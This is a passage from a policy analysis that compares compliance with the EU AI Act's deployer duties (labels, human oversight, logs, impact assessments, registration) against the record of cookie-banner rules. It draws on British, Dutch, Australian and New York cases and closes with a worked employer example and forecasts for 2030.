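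No one can separate the effect of the budget rule from the effects of the deadline, the support team and the parliamentary criticism. Departments published records for 100% of the tools on a list they had compiled themselves, so a tool they overlooked or wrongly left out does not lower that figure. The Government Digital Service maintains that the records give a full picture of how central government services use algorithms. Murray told parliament in February 2026 that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in use. The deadline also did not cover the other public bodies, such as agencies and regulators, whose records the government is still collecting.

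### The Dutch register

The Netherlands opened its algorithm register in 2022 and has also relied on political pressure rather than a legal duty. In 2024 the Court of Audit found that the organisations had registered only 5% of the 433 AI systems, or about 22. Many of the 433 were experiments or no longer in use, so the fairest comparison is with the 120 systems in use. Even if all 22 were among those, only 18% of the systems in use would have been registered.

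The register has since grown, from 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025). These totals include ordinary algorithms as well as AI, and entries from local government, so they cannot be used to update the 5% figure. After members of parliament passed several motions demanding faster progress, the departments responded by promising to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025 and by publishing plans for other algorithms with a large effect on people.

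Those plans allow a better comparison for individual organisations. In 2025 the Dutch customs service had identified 48 such algorithms and published all of them. The tax authority had identified 84 and dealt with 39, some of which it combined, leaving 35 entries in the register. Customs had thus dealt with 100% of its list and the tax authority with 46%, although the two do similar work under the same political leadership.

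In September 2025 the ministry decided not to make registration a legal duty for now. It preferred to develop common standards that independent auditors can test, and asked the government's internal audit service to examine whether the entries are correct and complete. That examination could show whether organisations left tools off their lists, which the British figures do not show.

Australia's government avoided most of this problem by requiring federal agencies, from February 2025, to publish a general statement on how they use AI, whatever tools they have. The live tracker in ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* lists 126 agencies, of which 112 have published a statement, 11 are exempt and three have yet to publish. The publication rate among non-exempt agencies is therefore 97%. Anyone can calculate this rate because there is a list of agencies,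 whereas there is no list of algorithms. The statements are a much weaker form of disclosure, though. They need not describe each tool, and the tracker found no original wording in one agency's statement.

### Comparison with the cookie record

| Rule | Whom it binds | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use certain hiring tools in New York City | Seldom, because the employer decides whether the law covers its tool | Researchers, the city, the State Comptroller | Audits from 5% of employers with jobs in the city |
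| Impact assessments under the GDPR | Organisations that use personal data in high-risk ways | No | Netherlands Court of Audit, for government AI only | No risk assessment for 54% of systems, or for a third of high-risk ones |
| British algorithm records | Departments and some other public bodies | Only if they already know of the tool | Government Digital Service, a parliamentary committee | A record for every tool on the departments' own lists |
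| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies, by agreement and not by law | Only if they already know of the tool | Netherlands Court of Audit | 5% of AI systems in 2024, with rapid growth since |

These results depended a lot on whether someone asked each organisation on a list what it had. British officials did this, and records rose from about six to 125 in two years. New York's department waited for complaints and reviewed only employers that had already published. The Dutch Court of Audit asked everyone but had no power to make them register anything. Cookie compliance likewise improved most steeply after the British regulator tested 1,000 websites one by one.

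They agree less well on penalties. French websites mostly ignored guidance until the CNIL fined Google and Facebook, whereas British departments published their records without any threat of a fine. But a government can instruct its own departments and withhold their budgets, and no market surveillance authority has that kind of power over a private employer. Of the four cases in the table, only New York tests how private firms respond to a rule on AI, and the authority there could fine them but hardly ever did.

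The cases differ most in formal compliance. Most websites put up a banner, though many then tracked visitors who refused, while few New York employers posted even the required audit summary. Edelman's account of symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt the visible signs of obeying a law, fits the websites much better than the employers. A banner is easy to add and, if its design steers people towards "accept", helps the website keep tracking them. An audit summary may expose an employer to a lawsuit, and the employer can easily claim that the law doesn't apply. Organisations seem readier to produce paperwork when it protects them than when it could incriminate them. An impact assessment could do either, depending on who can read it.

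Organisations also have much less room to argue that the cookie rule does not cover them, so researchers could measure non-compliance directly. In New York and in the Dutch and British governments, organisations had to identify and classify their own tools before anyone else could measure compliance. Low figures under such rules may therefore count lawful behaviour as non-compliance, as could be the case for the 23 employers who replied that the law did not apply to them, and high figures, such as the British departments' 100%, may omit tools that nobody listed.

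## Which conditions carry over to deployers, duty by duty?

When the AI Act's transparency duties took effect in August 2026, several commentators called AI labels the new cookie banners. The comparison fits the labelling of AI-written articles best, because many of the deployers are websites funded by advertising, and outsiders are even less likely to spot a missing label than unlawful tracking. It fits log-keeping worst, because a company earns almost nothing by deleting its logs.

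### Two claims in one slogan

FEDMA, a marketing trade body, argues in *EU AI Labeling rules* (3 August 2026) that years of privacy notices and cookie banners left people tired instead of informed, and that AI labels will do the same. The consultancy Renascence made the same prediction that day in *EU AI Act Disclosure Rules Risk Repeating Cookie-Banner Fatigue* (2026). According to Cooley's *AI’s ‘Cookie Banner’ Moment*, a partner at the law firm told the *Financial Times* that the Act had largely felt abstract until now, but consumers would begin to see labels.

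These comments are mostly about readers. The most detailed is Irfan (2026), *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*. Irfan expects people to stop noticing labels once they are everywhere, and fears they will assume that anything without a label is authentic. He wants regulators to require tests of how many people can explain what a label means.

Deployers who label their deepfakes comply with this duty even if readers ignore the labels. None of these commentators offers evidence about whether firms will provide them.

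Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a disclosure does not count if people can easily overlook it, for example because it sits in the terms of use or under layers of menus. A deployer that hides its label is therefore in breach, but a deployer with a noticeable label is not in breach merely because people have lost interest in it.

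Fatigue also matters differently for cookie banners and AI labels. A website uses a cookie banner to ask visitors for a decision and earns more when they click "accept", so it profits from visitors who are too tired to look for another button. A deployer may want to make an AI label small, but has no reason to make it a nuisance, because the label doesn't require a decision.

FEDMA, whose members would have to do much of the labelling, also overstates how many labels the law requires. Its examples include an image resized with AI and a marketing text put through a grammar check. The European Commission considers that rescaling or colour correction in an advertisement usually has only a minor effect on viewers and so does not create a deepfake. The duty to label text covers only publications on matters of public interest. Advertisers will still need many labels because, under the guidelines,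 deepfakes include AI-made images that make a product look better than it is and realistic people who do not exist.

### What firms learned from the GDPR

Many company lawyers are more hopeful. In Bloomberg Government's *Europe’s Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025), Keith Enright, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer of Google, argues that the skills companies built for the GDPR will also help them under the AI Act. The head of the legal search company Jus Mundi reported that his firm prepared early with its existing compliance teams and did not feel that this cost much more. A privacy officer recommended writing one combined assessment where the two laws overlap. The amended AI Act now makes that easier for fundamental rights impact assessments.

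This is a good argument about paperwork but a weaker one about conduct. A company with privacy staff already knows how to write an assessment, word a notice and keep records. But the most popular websites, which are probably the most likely to employ such staff, honoured cookie refusals less often than smaller sites did. Privacy staff make a rule cheaper to follow, but they do not remove the income from breaking it.

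The companies interviewed are also unusually keen to comply. Jus Mundi, Ikea and IBM had all signed the AI Pact, in which nearly 200 businesses promised to apply the Act's principles early. A start-up that handles no personal data has no GDPR experience to reuse. In many firms, the people who publish AI-made images work in marketing, separate from the privacy office.

### Nine conditions applied to ten duties

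The table compares each deployer duty with the cookie rule on the nine conditions that affect compliance. A plus means the condition favours compliance with the duty more than with the cookie rule, an equals sign means about the same, and a minus means less. A question mark means nobody can tell yet. The ratings are judgements, and adding up the signs would be misleading because the conditions do not matter equally.

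| Duty | Visible breach | Low gain from a breach | Few duty-holders | Organised complainants | Clear rule | Suppliers' defaults | Regulator capacity | Penalties | Stable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on deepfakes | – | + | = | = | – | = | – | ? | + |
| Labels on AI-written text | – | = | = | – | – | – | – | ? | + |
| Notices of emotion recognition | – | ? | + | = | + | ? | – | ? | + |
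| AI literacy | – | + | – | – | – | = | – | – | – |
| Human oversight | – | = | + | – | – | + | – | ? | – |
| Log-keeping | – | + | + | – | + | + | – | ? | – |
| Informing workers and applicants | – | + | + | + | + | = | – | ? | – |
| Impact assessments | – | + | + | – | = | + | – | – | – |
| Registration by public bodies | – | + | + | = | + | + | – | – | – |
| Prohibited uses | – | + | + | + | = | + | – | + | + |

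### Where the cookie record is too optimistic

Two columns contain only minus signs. The first is visibility. A researcher can see that an image has no label but often cannot tell whether AI made it. Since 2 December 2026, even providers of older systems have had to put machine-readable marks in their output, which should help if platforms stop removing them.

The difficulty with text is the exemption for articles that a person has reviewed. Under the guidelines, whoever holds editorial responsibility should publish a name or function, with contact details, where readers can easily find it, which allows a partial check. A site that publishes AI-written articles on politics without labelling them or naming anyone responsible would struggle to claim the exemption. A crawler could look for such sites, but it could not tell whether a named editor had read the articles.

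Notices of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are even harder to check. The European Commission's two examples of a proper notice are a pop-up shown before a computer game reads the player's face and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age. A visitor who did not know about the cameras would not notice that the sign was missing.

Regulator capacity is the other condition to compare, because most member states were late in appointing their AI Act authorities. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, a Stanford Law School student paper, predicts that the GDPR's uneven enforcement will recur under the AI Act because both laws rely heavily on national authorities.

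Her example is a dispute over Meta. Ireland's data protection authority at first accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to process their data for targeted advertising. Other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish authority, which then fined Meta €390 million. Under the AI Act, the Commission can settle disputes about an authority's restrictions on a particular system, but the Act has no similar procedure for cases that a national authority never opens. Zhou also sees an advantage in the AI Act's risk categories, which may help authorities use their staff where it matters most if the categories are clear enough.

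Some duties are also vaguer than the basic cookie rule. A deployer has to decide case by case whether an image is a deepfake, based on whether the people likely to see it, including children or elderly people, could take it for authentic. The deployer's intentions do not matter.

The vagueness of the AI literacy duty suits employers. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and an employer that copies one will probably be safe even if its staff learn little.

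Legislators have just postponed the high-risk rules at the last minute, and some deployers will wait to see whether they do so again before December 2027. Deployers' labelling duties and the original bans came into force on schedule, so firms have less reason to delay complying with them.

### Where the cookie record is too pessimistic

A website that ignores cookie refusals earns money by doing so every day, whereas most breaches by deployers only save some effort. A council that does not register an AI system avoids filling in a form, and a bank that skips an impact assessment avoids a few weeks of work. Under Becker's model, in which a firm weighs its gain against the expected penalty, even a small risk of a fine could deter such breaches.

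Human oversight and labelling AI-written text are exceptions. Oversight takes staff time, which many employers buy the software to save. A website that fills its pages with AI-written news earns advertising income from them, much as a site earns income from tracking. Adding a label is free, but the website may fear that readers or advertisers would leave.

The second difference is that the AI Act also places duties on the supplier. A company that sells a high-risk system must build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee it, and must write instructions for its customers. If it fails, it risks the same fines as they do. With cookie banners, authorities have mostly pursued the websites and left the suppliers alone. Under the amended Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, an authority can demand a provider's documentation and test data, and can order it to correct a faulty system,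 normally within 15 working days. One such order could improve the default settings for every employer that uses the software.

This helps much more with logs than with oversight. A supplier can make a system store its logs for six months, but it cannot give a personnel manager the time to read applications or the authority to overrule the system's ranking.

The supplier also classifies the system, whereas New York left that decision to employers. Even if the supplier concludes that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk, it must enter the system in the EU database. An employer therefore has less room to decide that the law doesn't cover it, although it can still avoid the law by using an older system whose design hasn't changed.

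Deployers get help with labelling mainly from the code of practice, which includes icons for AI-generated content (Cooley, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Firms that have not signed the code may face more requests for information.

Consent companies have also noticed the new market. Cookiebot's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026) explains the new duties to website owners. More than half of the sites with a Cookiebot banner and a "reject" button kept tracking people who refused, so buying a compliance product from a specialist does not guarantee compliance.

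High-risk deployers are probably also fewer than websites, though nobody has counted them. Their number could rise quickly as hiring software spreads. Some, such as banks, already have a supervisor that knows them, and public bodies answer to parliaments and audit offices, as the Dutch and British cases showed. But most owners of small websites have never heard from a data protection authority.

Workers, unlike website visitors, also have representatives whom the employer must inform along with the workers themselves. A works council, the elected body that represents staff in many European companies, therefore knows whether the employer told it about a system. Unions can bargain for better terms, because the Act lets national laws and collective agreements protect workers more than it does.

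### An employer with 300 staff

Imagine a private manufacturer in 2028 with 300 employees and €40 million in turnover. It screens CVs with bought software, and its marketing team posts AI-generated images. The software first came onto the market that year, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.

The firm probably does not need to label an image of a real machine in front of an AI-made mountain, but it does if AI has made the machine look sleeker than it is. It probably also needs to label a recruitment advert showing an employee who does not exist. If an advertising agency made the pictures and the firm had no say in whether the agency used AI, the agency is the deployer and the firm has no duty to label them.

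With 300 staff, the firm is too big to be a small or medium-sized enterprise, which must have fewer than 250. But it is a small mid-cap, so its maximum fine for most breaches is 3% of its €40 million turnover, or €1.2 million. For banned uses, its maximum is €35 million, compared with €2.8 million for a firm with the same turnover and 200 staff.

| Duty | What an outsider can see | Who might complain | Maximum fine |
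|---|---|---|---|
| Label deepfakes | The image and the missing label, but not how the firm made it | Competitors, consumer groups, any viewer | €1.2 million |
| Support AI literacy | Nothing | An employee, in theory | Set by national law |
| Assign competent human oversight | Nothing, except perhaps a rejection that arrives within minutes | An employee in the personnel department | €1.2 million |
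| Keep logs for six months | Nothing | Probably nobody, until a lawsuit or inspection needs them | €1.2 million |
| Inform workers and their representatives | Nothing, but the works council knows | The works council or a union | €1.2 million |
| Inform applicants | That no notice arrived, but not that software was involved | Rejected applicants, groups against discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Explain a decision on request | Only the applicant who asked knows the answer | That applicant | Set by national law |
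| Avoid banned uses, such as reading emotions at work | Nothing | Employees, unions | €35 million |

Three duties do not apply to the firm. It provides no public services, so it does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It does not have to register its use of the system, because only public bodies must do that. The supplier has to register the software, so a campaign group could find the product in the EU database but not who uses it. The firm also does not have to give notice of emotion recognition, because CV-screening software that reads only text does not recognise emotions. If the firm added a tool that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would probably break the ban on doing so at work.

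The firm's greatest enforcement risk comes from its marketing images. A rival that uses honest photographs of its own machines has a reason to complain, and can do so under Article 85 without showing that the images harmed it. The authority could then ask how the firm made the images, and a false answer would carry a separate fine of up to €400,000. The firm could avoid this risk with one instruction to its designers.

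The CV software is different. Suppose 3,000 people apply each year and the software puts 2,400 of them at the bottom of the list. The designated overseer would need 200 hours a year to spend five minutes on each of those CVs. At an assumed cost of €40 an hour, the firm would save €8,000 a year by skipping this work. That is an upper estimate for this part of the job, because Article 26 does not require anyone to open every CV.

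The €8,000 saving is about as large as the €6,700 that the news site with 100,000 regular users could earn by ignoring refusals. But €6,700 was 2.3% of the most the site could earn from advertising, while €8,000 is 0.02% of the manufacturer's turnover. The manufacturer's managers are unlikely to break the law on purpose for that amount. They are more likely to leave the bottom of the list unread because everyone is busy and skipping it has no consequences.

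A purely calculating firm would still have little to fear. If the risk of a fine were 0.21% a year, the generous estimate for French websites, even the maximum of €1.2 million would make an expected fine of only:

0.0021 × €1,200,000 = €2,520

The chance of the maximum fine would have to reach about 0.67% a year before the expected fine exceeded the saving. With a more realistic fine of €50,000, the chance would have to reach 16%.

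The firm also has a reason not to look for problems. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test for bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. It does not require them to test. If a test showed that the software had led the firm to discriminate unlawfully, that could count as a "serious incident", because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The firm would then have to tell the supplier and the authority immediately. New York employers paid for audits and then kept some of them private, whereas a European employer can avoid getting an embarrassing result by not testing.

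### A forecast for each duty

The forecasts below are for the end of 2030, three years after the Annex III duties begin. They assume that legislators keep the current dates and that most authorities act mainly on complaints, as they have with cookies. The baseline is the 2023 crawl's estimate that about 15% of sites with an "accept" button both let visitors refuse cookies and honoured the refusal. "Better" means that more than 25% of deployers bound by a duty meet it in practice, "similar" that 10% to 25% do, and "worse" that fewer than 10% do.

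The cookie rule had been in national law for twelve years by 2023, so the comparison puts the AI Act at a disadvantage. Low confidence means only that the forecast is more likely than either alternative. Moderate confidence means about a two-in-three chance that the forecast is right, and high confidence means about nine in ten.

| Duty | Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
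| Labels on deepfakes | Better | Low | In a sample of advertisements by known companies, fewer than a quarter of the deepfakes have a label |
| Labels on AI-written text | Worse | Moderate | Editing records show that at least a tenth of the publishers who put out AI text on public matters without review label it |
| Notices of emotion recognition | Similar | Low | Visits to a supplier's customers find notices at more than a quarter of them, or at fewer than a tenth |
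| AI literacy | Better in large firms, similar in small ones | Low | In a random survey, fewer than a quarter of large firms, or more than a quarter of small ones, have taken any measure |
| Human oversight | Similar | Low | Inspectors who compare logs with decisions find real oversight at more than a quarter of deployers, or at fewer than a tenth |
| Log-keeping | Better | High | In random inspections, fewer than a quarter of deployers can produce six months of logs |
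| Informing workers | Better | Moderate | In a survey of works councils at firms with high-risk systems, fewer than a quarter heard about the system before its use |
| Informing applicants | Better | Low | In test applications to employers known to use such software, fewer than a quarter give notice |
| Impact assessments | Better | Moderate | An audit office's list of systems shows that fewer than a quarter had an assessment before first use |
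| Registration by public bodies | Better | Moderate | An audit office finds fewer than a quarter of the systems it knows of in the EU database |
| Prohibited uses | Better | High | Among employers whose software can read emotions, more than three-quarters use that function unlawfully |

The duty to label AI-generated text has the worst outlook for compliance. Publishers have an incentive to break it, much as websites do with the rules on tracking, and a breach is almost impossible to prove from outside. A publisher who only skims an article for spelling mistakes can say that an editor reviewed it, and only the publisher's own records would show otherwise. A few cases based on evidence from former employees could change this forecast, because publishers would then know that an authority could check the claim.

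Deepfake labels look more promising because a noticeable label fulfils nearly the whole duty, whereas a "reject" button can be present and still be useless. The 33% found on sensitive posts in August 2026 gives this forecast little support because it does not measure deployers' compliance. Confidence is low mainly for this reason, and because advertisers may claim that their images mislead nobody.

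Log-keeping is the duty that depends least on goodwill, because software keeps logs unless somebody deletes them. An inspector on site can easily check the six-month minimum. The main risk is a contract under which the supplier holds the logs and deletes them sooner. Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control, so the deployer would often not be in breach.

The forecast for human oversight is the most open to dispute. Nearly every deployer will probably be able to name an overseer, so formal compliance should be far higher than with cookie banners. Any estimate of how many overseers will have the time, knowledge and authority to disagree with the system is a guess. The result could easily be "better" if banks make up a large share of high-risk deployers, since they already have staff who check credit models, but it could be "worse" if most are ordinary employers like the manufacturer.

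For impact assessments, the nearest evidence comes from the Dutch government, where two-thirds of the AI systems that organisations themselves rated high-risk had some risk assessment. That is well above 25%, but it is easier to count completed questionnaires than to judge how carefully they were filled in. Registration is likely to be poor at first and improve later, as it did in the British records, because older public-sector systems have until August 2030 to comply.

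All the forecasts would rise if authorities followed the British example and tested deployers from a list. The effect would be greatest for groups that are already listed or easy to list, such as large advertisers, banks and public bodies. Another postponement would push back every forecast for high-risk systems but would not affect the labels or the bans.

Researchers can test the forecast for deepfake labels first, starting now with the advertising archives that very large platforms must publish. They will have to wait until at least 2028 to test the forecasts that depend on works councils, audit offices or inspectors' access to logs.
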